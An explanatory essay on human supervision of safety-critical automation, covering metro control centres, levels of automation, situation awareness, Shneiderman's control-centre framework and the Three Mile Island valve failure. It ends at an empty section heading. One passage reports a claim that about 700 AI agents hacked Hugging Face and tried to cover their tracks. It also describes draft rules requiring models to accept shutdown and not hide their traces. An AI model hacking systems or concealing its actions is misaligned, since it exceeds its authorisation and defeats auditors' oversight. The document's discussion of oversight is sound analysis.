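# Control centres or autonomy: human supervision, situation awareness and audit trails in safety-critical automation

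## What supervising an automated system means

In human supervision of automation, a machine runs a process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches it and can step in. Power stations, airliners, ships and metros work this way. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, and designers disagree about how much human supervision helps in such systems. Some think a person at a console makes a highly automated machine safe, while others think the person adds little, or even adds risk. Both sides use terms that human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, have developed since the 1960s. A single metro control room illustrates most of these terms.

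### A control room for trains without drivers

Sydney's metro trains have no drivers. When the operator enlarged its control centre ahead of a new line under the city, Sydney Metro (2024) described seven new consoles, a display 17 metres wide, and pictures from 3,500 cameras at stations, on trains and in tunnels. The combined fleet was to be 45 trains. Staff there can make announcements to passengers, contact the police and emergency services directly, and coordinate the response to incidents, but they do not drive the trains. According to Sydney Metro's *Behind the scenes* (2022), the train control system continuously protected and operated every train, and eight people worked in shifts round the clock to look after what was then a fleet of 22.

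A team supervises Copenhagen's driverless metro. Metro Service's *Working in the Control Room* lists three jobs: traffic controller, passenger information operator and control room supervisor. Control centre staff know where driverless trains are because each train fixes its position using beacons along the track and reports it to the centre, according to Alstom's *Who drives the driverless train?*, a manufacturer's own account.

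A control centre is a place, with its staff and displays, from which people supervise one or many automated systems. Automation is a machine carrying out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do, such as a lift door closing on a timer. Autonomy is a machine choosing and carrying out its own actions, within set limits, without a person approving each one. Writers often swap the two terms. A metro train that brakes when it detects something on the track has some autonomy, but none over its destination. A system can have autonomy and still be supervised, as when a controller watches the train while it does its own braking.

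*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets out what should happen when an object such as a passenger's bag blocks a door on a train with no staff aboard. The doors stop closing, reopen and try again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the controller receives an alarm, and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Before releasing the train, that person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. The train cannot move, even on the controller's command, until the system confirms that the doors are closed and locked.

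That last provision is an interlock, a built-in block that prevents a dangerous action unless specified conditions are met. It applies to the supervisor as well as the machine. The written reasons would go into an audit trail, a time-stamped record of what a system sensed, decided and did, and of what people told it to do.

While trains run normally, the controller is *on the loop*, which means they watch and can stop an action but do not approve each one. After the doors fail to close too many times, the controller becomes *in the loop*, because the train will not leave without a person's approval.

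### The supervisor's five tasks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave this kind of work its standard description when he called it supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it in a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, people set starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information from a computer that itself "closes a control loop". In the loose sense, the computer only turns raw data into a digestible display, or a general command into detailed actions, without acting on fresh information by itself.

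Closing a loop means acting, sensing the result and correcting, with no person in between. An experimental manipulator arm at MIT, part of research on undersea work in the late 1970s, did this on a very small scale. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position and keyed in a short program to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the program repeated without the operator commanding each turn. If it met less, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. The operator could also take the control stick or press a stop button at any point.

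Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps, which translate readily to a metro:

1. **Plan.** Decide what the automation should do and when it should stop, such as how many trains to run tonight.
2. **Instruct.** Put the plan into the computer.
3. **Monitor.** Watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments, perhaps holding a train at a platform for half a minute.
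4. **Intervene.** Break into the automatic control to stop one task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. **Learn.** Draw on what happened to plan better.

Monitoring and adjusting form a fast inner loop. Intervening leads back to instructing over a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning more slowly still. In a restatement published by the HFES, the professional society for human-factors research, Sheridan adds diagnosing problems as a separate task between monitoring and intervening. This matters because a supervisor who sees an alarm but cannot tell what caused it has little to base an intervention on.

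Some supervision is trivial. A lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" is supervising, because the press overrides an automatic mode. Supervising a nuclear plant is harder, and Sheridan and Hennessy found that people and electronics divide the work according to the severity of the failure. In an extreme abnormality, electronics trigger the emergency systems, such as the insertion of control rods, and people take the follow-up actions. People manage the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

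Supervisory control is appealing because one supervisor with one computer can serve many lower-level controllers, which lets a handful of people look after dozens of trains. Much of the trouble with it arises because the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in the system, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access. In 1984, the reason given for keeping a person in the role was that people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the criteria and equations for them in advance. That was a judgement about the computers of the time, and much of the present dispute is over how far it still holds, and for which machines.

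### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of how much the computer should do comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The scale has ten levels, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| The person does everything | 1 | Gives no help |
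| The computer proposes | 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| | 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| | 4 | Suggests one |
| The computer acts if the person agrees | 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves |
| The computer acts unless the person objects | 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| The computer acts on its own | 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
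| | 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| | 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| | 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes the operator from in the loop to on the loop. If the operator is distracted or absent and does not respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the machine's share of the work barely changes, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator is told.

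Later designers relied on the list more heavily than was intended. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people had taken it, and objects that it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The list also uses one number to describe a whole system, even though a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and almost none of another.

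In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. The British rules for unattended trains, for example, divide the work between people and the machine differently for stopping at an obstacle and for setting off again afterwards.

| Stage | Stopping for an obstacle on the track | Setting off again |
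|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machine: sensors scan ahead, further out at higher speed | Shared: alarms and cameras inform the controller |
| Analysing it | Machine: detects an obstacle in the train's path | Mostly human: an authorised person identifies the suspected cause |
| Deciding | Machine | Human: the person authorises the movement |
| Acting | Machine: applies the brakes | Machine: the train drives itself, once its own systems confirm that it is safe to move |

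The machine probably brakes without human approval because braking unnecessarily causes a delay, while braking late can kill someone. Setting off wrongly can also kill someone, but there is time to get approval first.

Railways have their own scale, with grades of automation from 0 to 4, which also assigns work function by function. In the Office of Rail and Road's version, the system at grade 2 sets a safe route and keeps trains apart, but staff still watch for people and obstacles on the track. At grade 3 the system takes over that watching, while staff on the train may still handle the doors and must deal with emergencies. At grade 4 no staff need to be on the train, and the only listed function that may still involve people is the rare, difficult work of detecting and managing emergencies, which falls to the system, the control centre staff or both.

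Remote operation of road vehicles divides the stages differently again. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, distinguish two ways a remote person can help an automated car in a situation it cannot handle. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or permission and the car continues to drive itself. For instance, the person may identify an object, which helps with analysis, or approve a manoeuvre, which helps with the decision. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes, and so takes over the action as well.

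The division can also change during operation. O'Hara and Higgins, writing for the US nuclear regulator, describe adaptive automation, in which the degree of automation changes when, for example, the operator's workload rises or performance drops.

### What a supervisor needs to know

However the work is divided between person and machine, anyone who may have to intervene must know what is going on. This is usually called situation awareness. The usual account comes from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer who formally defined it in 1988. She describes three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

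When a train stops in a tunnel, a controller at the first level knows that it is standing between two stations with its doors closed and an obstacle alarm active. At the second, the controller understands that the train braked for something on the track, that it will not restart without authorisation, and that the train behind has to wait. At the third, the controller expects that trains will queue back to the platforms within minutes and that passengers may lose patience and climb out onto the track. A controller can reach the first level without the others, correctly noting every reading on the screen but not seeing that an evacuation is imminent.

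One of the two main ways to measure situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher freezes a simulation at unannounced moments, blanks the screens and asks the operator which trains are stopped, why, and which will be late next. The answers are then checked against the true state of the simulation, so the score does not depend on how operators rate themselves. However, the method interrupts the task, may hint at what to watch for, and is hard to use in a working control room.

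Operators can instead rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, they score the demand on their attention (*D*), the attention they had to give (*S*) and their understanding of the situation (*U*), which are combined as *U* − (*D* − *S*). Someone who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4 gets 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. Self-rating takes little effort and works in the field, but an operator who has missed something does not know it and may report excellent understanding.

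Some critics doubt the concept of situation awareness itself. They point out that after an accident, investigators infer that the operator lost awareness because he or she did the wrong thing, then use the lost awareness to explain the wrong action. Pausing a simulation to question the operator largely avoids this circular reasoning, because it tests knowledge separately from performance. One meta-analysis found that the resulting scores predict performance, but it included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which pushes the average up, so the question is less settled than that finding may suggest.

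An experiment can also combine the stages of automation with the levels of awareness. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes an air traffic simulation with four modes of control, one for each stage, and a measure of the controller's perception, comprehension and projection. Such a design can test whether automating information gathering leaves the supervisor better informed than automating decisions.

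### Three positions

People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what to build. Shneiderman would combine a high degree of automation with strong human control, backed by detailed audit trails. For self-driving cars, he would have people exercise that control from regional centres like those used in air traffic control. Advocates of assured autonomy hold that evidence gathered beforehand, together with interlocks and a fallback state such as a parked car or a shut-down reactor, can make a machine safe enough to need no supervisor. Sceptics distrust supervision as organisations usually practise it, because a job that is mostly watching exposes people to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes this risk for staff on automated railways.

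## The case for control centres: high automation under human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued for about thirty years that people should control their software, however capable it becomes. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls his public debates in early 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on their user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and direct. His case for control centres applies that preference to machines that can kill people, though it works better in some settings than in others.

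He contrasts assured autonomy with control centres in chapter 15 of his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022). Under assured autonomy, the safety work comes before deployment, while in a control centre people keep working on safety as the machines run. The University of Maryland's outline of the book lists the chapter among similar pairs, such as "Teammates and tele-bots" (tele-bots are remotely operated machines) and "Social robots and active appliances". According to HFES's *Book Review*, he prefers one member of each pair.

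Stated as premises, his argument goes like this:

1. How much a machine automates and how much control people have over it are separate matters, so a design can have a lot of both.
2. Machines meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
3. People and organisations carry responsibility for what a machine does, and computers do not.
4. So people need the means to understand what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and change it.

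When many dangerous machines run at once, a control centre is the obvious place to put the means of human control. Shneiderman's argument is distinctive because it separates automation from human control. If every gain in automation reduced human control, the possibility of surprises and the need for human responsibility would be reasons to automate less, but Shneiderman wants to automate more.

### Two dimensions instead of one

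Shneiderman replaces Sheridan and Verplank's one-dimensional, ten-level scale with a two-dimensional grid. Automation runs from low to high on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four quadrants.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano: people want to do the task themselves and get better at it | Phone camera, lift: the machine does most of the work and the user directs it |
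| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine: a simple device does one thing | Pacemaker, anti-lock brakes: the machine acts by itself, often too fast for anyone to step in |

The phone camera is his most persuasive case. It sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for bad light. The user sees the picture before taking it, and if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen to refocus. A photographer with a fully manual camera makes far more decisions and may well get a worse picture.

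Shneiderman's claim is better read as one about whole tasks, because either the machine or the person must still have final control over any single decision, such as where to focus. Across a whole task, a machine can take over dozens of small decisions that nobody wanted to make and leave the user the few that determine the result.

He does not want every system to combine high automation with high human control. High automation with low control suits tasks that engineers understand well and that vary little, such as changing gear in a car. The computer can also take over more of a task as conditions become standard, as they did in lift shafts, and he accepts that a proven design may need less human supervision. This is a large concession to assured autonomy. The two sides disagree less about whether a machine may eventually run with little supervision than about what it must do to qualify,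 and how many machines already have.

Shneiderman also marks two danger zones at the edges of the square. His examples of excessive automation include the Boeing 737 MAX and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash. After the Tesla crash, US investigators warned against adding automation "because we can". In his view, the name "Autopilot" overstated what the car could do, and the design let drivers ignore warnings to watch the road.

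Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, and he proposes interlocks to prevent them. A breathalyser wired to the ignition stops a drunk driver from starting the car. Jet engines will not go into reverse thrust until a strain gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above about 315 °C. "High human control" in his sense is therefore some way short of the maximum, because it excludes abilities that nobody misses, such as reversing the engines in mid-air.

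### Surprises and responsibility

To support the premise about surprises, Shneiderman cites Google Flu Trends, which was meant to predict outbreaks so that health officials could send resources to the right places. It worked at first, but its success did not last, and Google eventually withdrew it. Its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and society. For cars, he lists snow-covered roads, unusual vehicles, vandals, construction zones, and directions from police or ambulance crews. Designers can easily foresee these categories, but particular cases are harder to foresee, such as an officer waving the car towards a lane that the map shows as closed.

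He also quotes the roboticist Robin Murphy's "law" that any deployed robot will fall short of the autonomy its makers aimed for, and that this will leave a gap in its coordination with the people around it. This is a reasonable prediction about new machines in untidy places, but it is too strong as a law, because a lift seems to do what its makers intended.

He treats the premise about responsibility mostly as a design principle. He rejects the popular idea of the computer as a teammate because it blurs who is responsible for what. He regards deadly "human mistakes" as design failures, which moves the blame from the console's operator to the people who built it. He spreads responsibility further by assigning each of the three qualities he wants to a different group. Engineers make a system reliable through testing and audit trails. Managers make it safe by inviting reports of problems and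 reviewing near misses. Outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers make it trustworthy, a word he prefers to "trusted" because people sometimes trust things that don't deserve it.

Whoever answers for an outcome needs some way to influence it, even when the machine is very reliable. This is a reason for human control, but it does not by itself justify a control centre. The maker and owner of a lift are responsible for it, and they meet that responsibility through design, testing and inspection, without anyone watching each ride. Responsibility requires only that somebody have control at some point. The case for live supervision also depends on the premise about surprises, since a surprise is by definition something that testing missed.

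### Four ways to run a pain pump

Shneiderman's fullest worked example is a pump that gives morphine to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice. Too little morphine leaves them in pain, and too much can kill them. He sketches one design for each quadrant.

| Design | Automation | Human control | Who sets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drip | Low | Low | Nobody, once it is running: the bag delivers the same amount at regular intervals |
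| Machine-set dose | High | Low | The machine, from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Patient trigger with lockout | Low | High | The patient, by squeezing a trigger, within fixed limits |
| Combined design | High | High | The patient asks for more, and the machine chooses a suitable amount |

Better sensors of the same kind would not fix the machine-set pump's flaw, which is that they can measure signs from the body but not how much pain the patient feels. The patient does know, and the trigger is a simple way to get that information into the system.

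The trigger creates a risk of overdose, so the design needs an interlock. The pump typically blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and caps the total over one to four hours. With a ten-minute lockout, a frightened patient who squeezes the trigger every minute gets six doses in the first hour instead of sixty, and the cap may reduce that further.

In the combined design, software uses sensors and machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease, and the patient can find out why the pump is withholding medication. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. They check that wards use the pumps safely, deal with power cuts and other failures, review the audit trails, and collect data for the next generation of pumps.

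The combined pump is an attractive design. Staff in a control centre could know that the same model of pump had failed on another ward an hour ago, which a patient with a bedside trigger could not. But Shneiderman offers the design only as a sketch. He cites clinical evidence that pumps of this type control pain safely when hospitals design and manage them well. That evidence concerns the general practice of letting patients dose themselves and doesn't test the hospital control centre.

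The sketch also doesn't fit the square well. With the simple trigger, the patient controls the timing and, within limits, the amount. In the combined design the machine sets the amount, so the patient loses control of that decision, although both pumps count as high in human control. The loss may be well justified, since the machine may set the amount better, but the two-dimensional picture was meant to make such trade-offs unnecessary. Shneiderman could reply that the patient cares about pain relief and controls that better than before. This is plausible for a patient holding a trigger, but staff who watch hundreds of pumps have a different kind of control.

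### When there is no time to ask

Some machines must act before anybody could approve or veto the action. Shneiderman's examples include pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. He accepts that they belong in the quadrant for high automation and low control, where people do their work before and after the machine acts. He asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring of the devices in use so that engineers can improve them. In a passage from the book quoted in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), he similarly argues that where rapid response makes autonomy necessary, "great care and constant review of performance" will make operation safer.

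The reviewer, Ben Dickson, summarises the control centre chapter as saying that trustworthy autonomy requires human supervision. Shneiderman himself makes a milder claim, that for many applications control centres "may provide more opportunities for human oversight". This is easier to defend because it allows for exceptions such as the pacemaker.

The exception is a big one, though, because human judgement would matter most in many of the places where there is least time for it. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman sorts applications by how much harm they can do. In the middle range, which includes medical and legal advice, he notes that an alert person may have time to think, consult a colleague or look more closely. But he writes that life-critical systems such as cars and defibrillators require rapid action and may have irreversible consequences. A supervisor can still do a great deal on slower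 timescales, by closing a road, withdrawing a faulty model or lowering a speed limit. Shneiderman gives this job to his regional centres for self-driving cars. Their staff would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust road speeds to the weather, but they would not be braking for a child who runs into the street.

### What the Pentagon's advisers meant

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, states in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". Shneiderman cites the report for its criticism of levels of autonomy, but this sentence also supports his case. If even military drones have human supervisors, then autonomy and supervision are compatible, and a design that combines them is ordinary.

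The board's reasons for dropping the levels closely match his. It objected that the levels focus on the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. It also noted that one machine can be at several levels at once. The board found that designers who tune a system for the situations they understand tend to make it brittle in others, which supports the premise about surprises.

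But "at some level" covers both the operator with a hand on the stick and the officer who approved the mission that morning. The board was trying to reassure military leaders who pictured computers taking uncontrolled action, because it thought such fears were holding back useful technology. Its main complaint was that US forces made too little use of autonomy that already worked, including automatic landing and automatic return to base when a drone loses its communications link. A drone returning to base this way is behaving safely while its operator cannot supervise it at all. The report is good evidence that human supervision and autonomy can go together, but it does not show that more supervision makes a machine safer.

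### Is the control the same?

The argument moves from cameras, lifts and thermostats to control centres, so it depends on "high human control" meaning roughly the same thing in both cases, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

A camera user operates one device for one purpose, which they know better than anyone. They see the result at once and can retake a bad picture. Someone who watches a hundred machines is carrying out other people's purposes. If they divide their attention evenly, each machine gets 36 seconds an hour, and some mistakes will be permanent.

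A camera and a fleet also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A camera takes no picture until somebody presses the button, so the photographer is in the loop and does no harm when distracted. A fleet carries on without its supervisor, who is only on the loop. A control room can have a stop button for every machine and still give its staff very little control in practice, if they notice trouble too late to use it.

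People who oppose such controls say that humans make many mistakes and that few users learn the controls. According to The Next Web, Shneiderman replies that good interface design can deal with both problems. He is clearly right about the camera, but he concedes more about the control room than his critics usually mention. He calls for future research into objective measures of control and autonomy, which means that the two axes of his square have no agreed scale. He also lists two difficult open questions, which are deskilling (the loss of skills that people will need when the automation fails) and how to stay vigilant when there is less and less to do.

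These last two complicate the claim that automation and control are separate. A designer can choose them separately, adding automation while keeping every override. But if operators lose practice and attention as the machine does more, automation indirectly reduces their control, and the old trade-off returns even though the overrides are still there. Whether that happens, and how badly, has to be settled by experiments rather than by the square.

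### Who has taken up the framework

Many researchers in human-centred AI have adopted the square, but they do not all present it in the same way. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents it as encouraging AI that people must be able to control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) labels the whole quadrant of high autonomy and low control a problem because it blurs who is to blame and encourages people to defer to the machine. Both are stricter than Shneiderman, who wrote that designers should aim for the top right "often, but not always" and put pacemakers in the quadrant that the second paper calls a problem.

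*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, calls the framework revolutionary and places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes. Shneiderman, however, gives spell-checking as an example of automation that carefully preserves the user's control. Either placement is defensible, because a spell-checker offers few settings but the writer can ignore everything it suggests. Without a measure, even the framework's supporters cannot settle where a spell-checker belongs, so the framework cannot be used to resolve an argument about a driverless fleet.

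In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct with similar aims for its own AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft's Human Control Requirements oblige a model to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. The model must also stay within its authorised scope, set no goals of its own, and not hide traces of its actions from human auditors. Customers can adjust much of a model's behaviour but cannot switch these rules off. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

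The rule about traces addresses a problem that pain pumps do not have, which is that an AI system may tamper with its own record. Shneiderman's audit trails assume that the machine will not do this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, spoke in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* of a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents that had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks.

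Microsoft is also less optimistic than Shneiderman about avoiding trade-offs. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes the company as wanting something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". Shneiderman would willingly give up autonomy, which he never wanted for its own sake. Giving up capability would be harder for him to accept, because he argues that good design can raise human control and performance together. Microsoft has not shown that he is wrong, but it is planning for that possibility.

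Microsoft also faces the measurement problem. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked the public, among other things, where the draft's language is "too loose to evaluate". Its first evaluations cover 15 behaviours, which testers break down into smaller traits they can score, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One scenario checks whether a model halts a file transfer without also undoing, unprompted, the steps it has already completed. Tests like this can establish that a machine stops properly when told to, but not whether a supervisor watching many machines would have noticed in time that this one needed stopping.

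## How a control centre keeps its operators informed

To stop a machine in time, a supervisor must first notice that something is wrong. Staff in a control centre are usually too far from the machine to see, hear or smell it, so they depend on screens, lights and alarms. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, describes paper mill operators who used to walk among the machines but now sit above the floor in a soundproof glass room. Their meters do not give them the information that their senses did.

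### What each feature does for the operator

Shneiderman's Prometheus Principles are design rules for restoring that information, and he illustrates them with a lift. Control rooms use the same rules and some features that a lift passenger rarely needs.

A display that continuously shows a system's state, such as the floor number above a lift door, saves people from having to ask. It also lets them notice a gradual change before it becomes a fault. A metro controller who can see every train on a line diagram may spot a gap opening between two of them well before either is late enough to set off an alarm.

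Previews show what is likely to come next. Electricity grid operators use contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen to the network if another line or power station failed. A preview gives operators more time to respond, but it is only as accurate as its model and data.

Progress reports help an operator tell a slow process from a stuck one, as the changing floor number does for someone waiting for a lift. A completion report, such as the lift's tone and opening doors, lets people turn their attention to something else. A false completion report can therefore be worse than none, because it leads the operator to stop watching a process that hasn't finished.

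Alarms draw attention to things the operator is not looking at, and ranking them helps the operator choose which to deal with first. Interlocks block some dangerous commands, but they can confuse an operator who does not know that one has engaged. If an open door is keeping a train from moving, the controller needs to see that, or may waste time looking for a fault in the motors.

Reversible actions let an operator act on a suspicion. Someone who can close a valve and reopen it a minute later can test a theory about a leak without being sure of it. Shneiderman also wants actions to be quick and incremental, so that the operator sees the result of a small step before taking a bigger one.

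An override lets people take over when the automation is wrong or the situation is unusual, as when firefighters take control of a lift. But people cannot use it if they do not know the automation exists. Shneiderman's example is MCAS, the automatic system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual control.

### Feedback for each action

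Feedback for each action is the easiest of these features to get subtly wrong, because a single light can stand for several facts. An operator in a control room who closes a valve half a kilometre away might want to know four things.

| Signal | How the control room could get it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The panel registers that the command has gone out | The command never arrives |
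| Command received | Equipment at the valve sends back an acknowledgement | The valve jams |
| Action carried out | A switch on the valve's stem detects its position | The valve leaks although it is shut |
| Intended effect achieved | A sensor in the pipe beyond shows that the flow has stopped | The sensor is faulty, or something else explains the reading |

Signals further down the table are more informative, but they also tend to be slower and more expensive. The first needs nothing outside the control room. The third needs a switch and a cable at every valve, and the fourth may take minutes to become clear because a hot pipe cools slowly.

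When the fourth signal shows that the intended effect has not appeared, the operator needs the earlier signals to find out why. A pipe may still be hot because the command was lost, the valve jammed, there is a second leak or the pipe has not had time to cool.

A domestic thermostat gives good feedback. The resident sees the new setting, hears the heating come on, and later sees the thermometer rise. If the house stays cold, it's fairly easy to work out where the fault is. The same feedback matters for commands that the automation gives on its own, since the supervisor may not be expecting them.

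### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, happened because a valve did not close when the automation signalled it to. *Account of the Accident*, the official narrative by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, follows the accident almost second by second.

Soon after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, as the pressure fell, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the system's total.

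A light on the panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators had therefore treated the first of the four signals as the third, the position of the valve itself, which nothing on the panel showed.

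The operators did have evidence about the fourth signal, the effect. The drain pipe beyond the valve should have cooled if the valve had closed, but it reached 285°F (141°C). One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of around 200°F. He attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief, normal opening. An indicator that is always in its danger range soon becomes useless as a warning. Water also collected in the building's sump, but the crew did not recognise that as a sign of the leak through the open valve either.

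Meanwhile the operators were misreading an accurate gauge. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and took this to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut that to less than 100, because they had been trained to keep the system from filling completely. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

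The missing signal was therefore one cause among several, and better training might have made up for it. *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (Ross, 1979) introduced a file that the US regulator sent to American plants after the accident, about a similar failure at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974. A relief valve stuck open there too, but the Swiss control room had a direct indication from a switch on the valve stem, as well as rising pressure and temperature in the tank that caught the steam. The operator shut the line two or three minutes after the reactor tripped, and the fuel was not damaged.

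The gap between two or three minutes and more than two hours is large, but the plants also differed in design, crew and complications. In a third case, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, operators took about 20 minutes to close off a stuck relief valve, and they too had interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, which probably prevented a worse outcome. Three incidents are too few to show how much of the delay came from the panel, but all three are consistent with the view that a signal showing the valve's true position saves time in an emergency.

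Three Mile Island had added the misleading light as a safety improvement after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. Even the engineers who investigated Beznau made the same mistake when they recommended new alarms to confirm that each relief valve had opened. They proposed to trigger the alarms from the pressure signals that control the valves, so the alarms would have shown only that the valves had been commanded to open.

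Other details of the accident show that correct signals may not be enough. Two lights on the same panel correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, nobody knows why the operators missed the other, and it took them eight minutes to find the problem. They could also have closed the backup valve that finally ended the leak at any point in those two hours. Closing it was reversible and would have tested the correct diagnosis, but nobody had made that diagnosis. One operator testified that they eventually closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

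### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman attributed accidents like these to automation that works silently, so that the crew know nothing about a growing problem until the machine can no longer handle it. He disagreed with the many people who, by the late 1980s, blamed such accidents on too much automation.

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. The crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet (9,600 metres) before they recovered it. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, this would also be automation, because somebody else would be flying. But the first officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction,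 and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

Norman uses a 1979 crash on Cape Cod, which involved no automation, to show that people can lose track of a situation even without it. The captain of a commuter plane had become incapacitated during the approach, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer did not realise, because this captain hardly ever answered his callouts. The case supports Norman's point, but it also weakens his thought experiment, because it shows that human colleagues do not always keep each other informed. In a simulator study that United Airlines had run before the crash, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

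Norman also concedes that the crews in his autopilot cases technically had the information, because the autopilot moves the pilots' own controls and anyone could have seen the wheel turning. In a third case, a fuel leak unbalanced an airliner, and the captain noticed the tilted wheel only after another officer pointed out an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the officer playing that role missed the tilted wheel even though he had read the incident report. Feedback therefore has to be noticeable as well as present, and it is much harder to specify what makes it noticeable.

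He suggested, plausibly, that designers neglect it because the automation works perfectly well without it. An engineer building an autopilot has finished when the plane flies level. He wanted automation to be either less intelligent, leaving more of the work to people, or intelligent enough to comment on its own behaviour as a colleague would. He thought any competent programmer could write a warning for a particular case, such as an autopilot correcting more than usual, but nobody in 1989 knew how to write warnings for problems the designer had not thought of.

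The disagreement over whether to blame "too much automation" or "too little feedback" is partly about words. Flying by hand also keeps a pilot informed, and automating the flying takes that away, so both descriptions fit the same accident. But they lead to different remedies. Those who blame too much automation would give some of the work back to people, while under Norman's argument the machine can keep the work as long as it keeps people informed. In a later essay, Norman restated his argument as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. This version is less hopeful because people can become complacent even with an excellent display.

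### When the alarms come all at once

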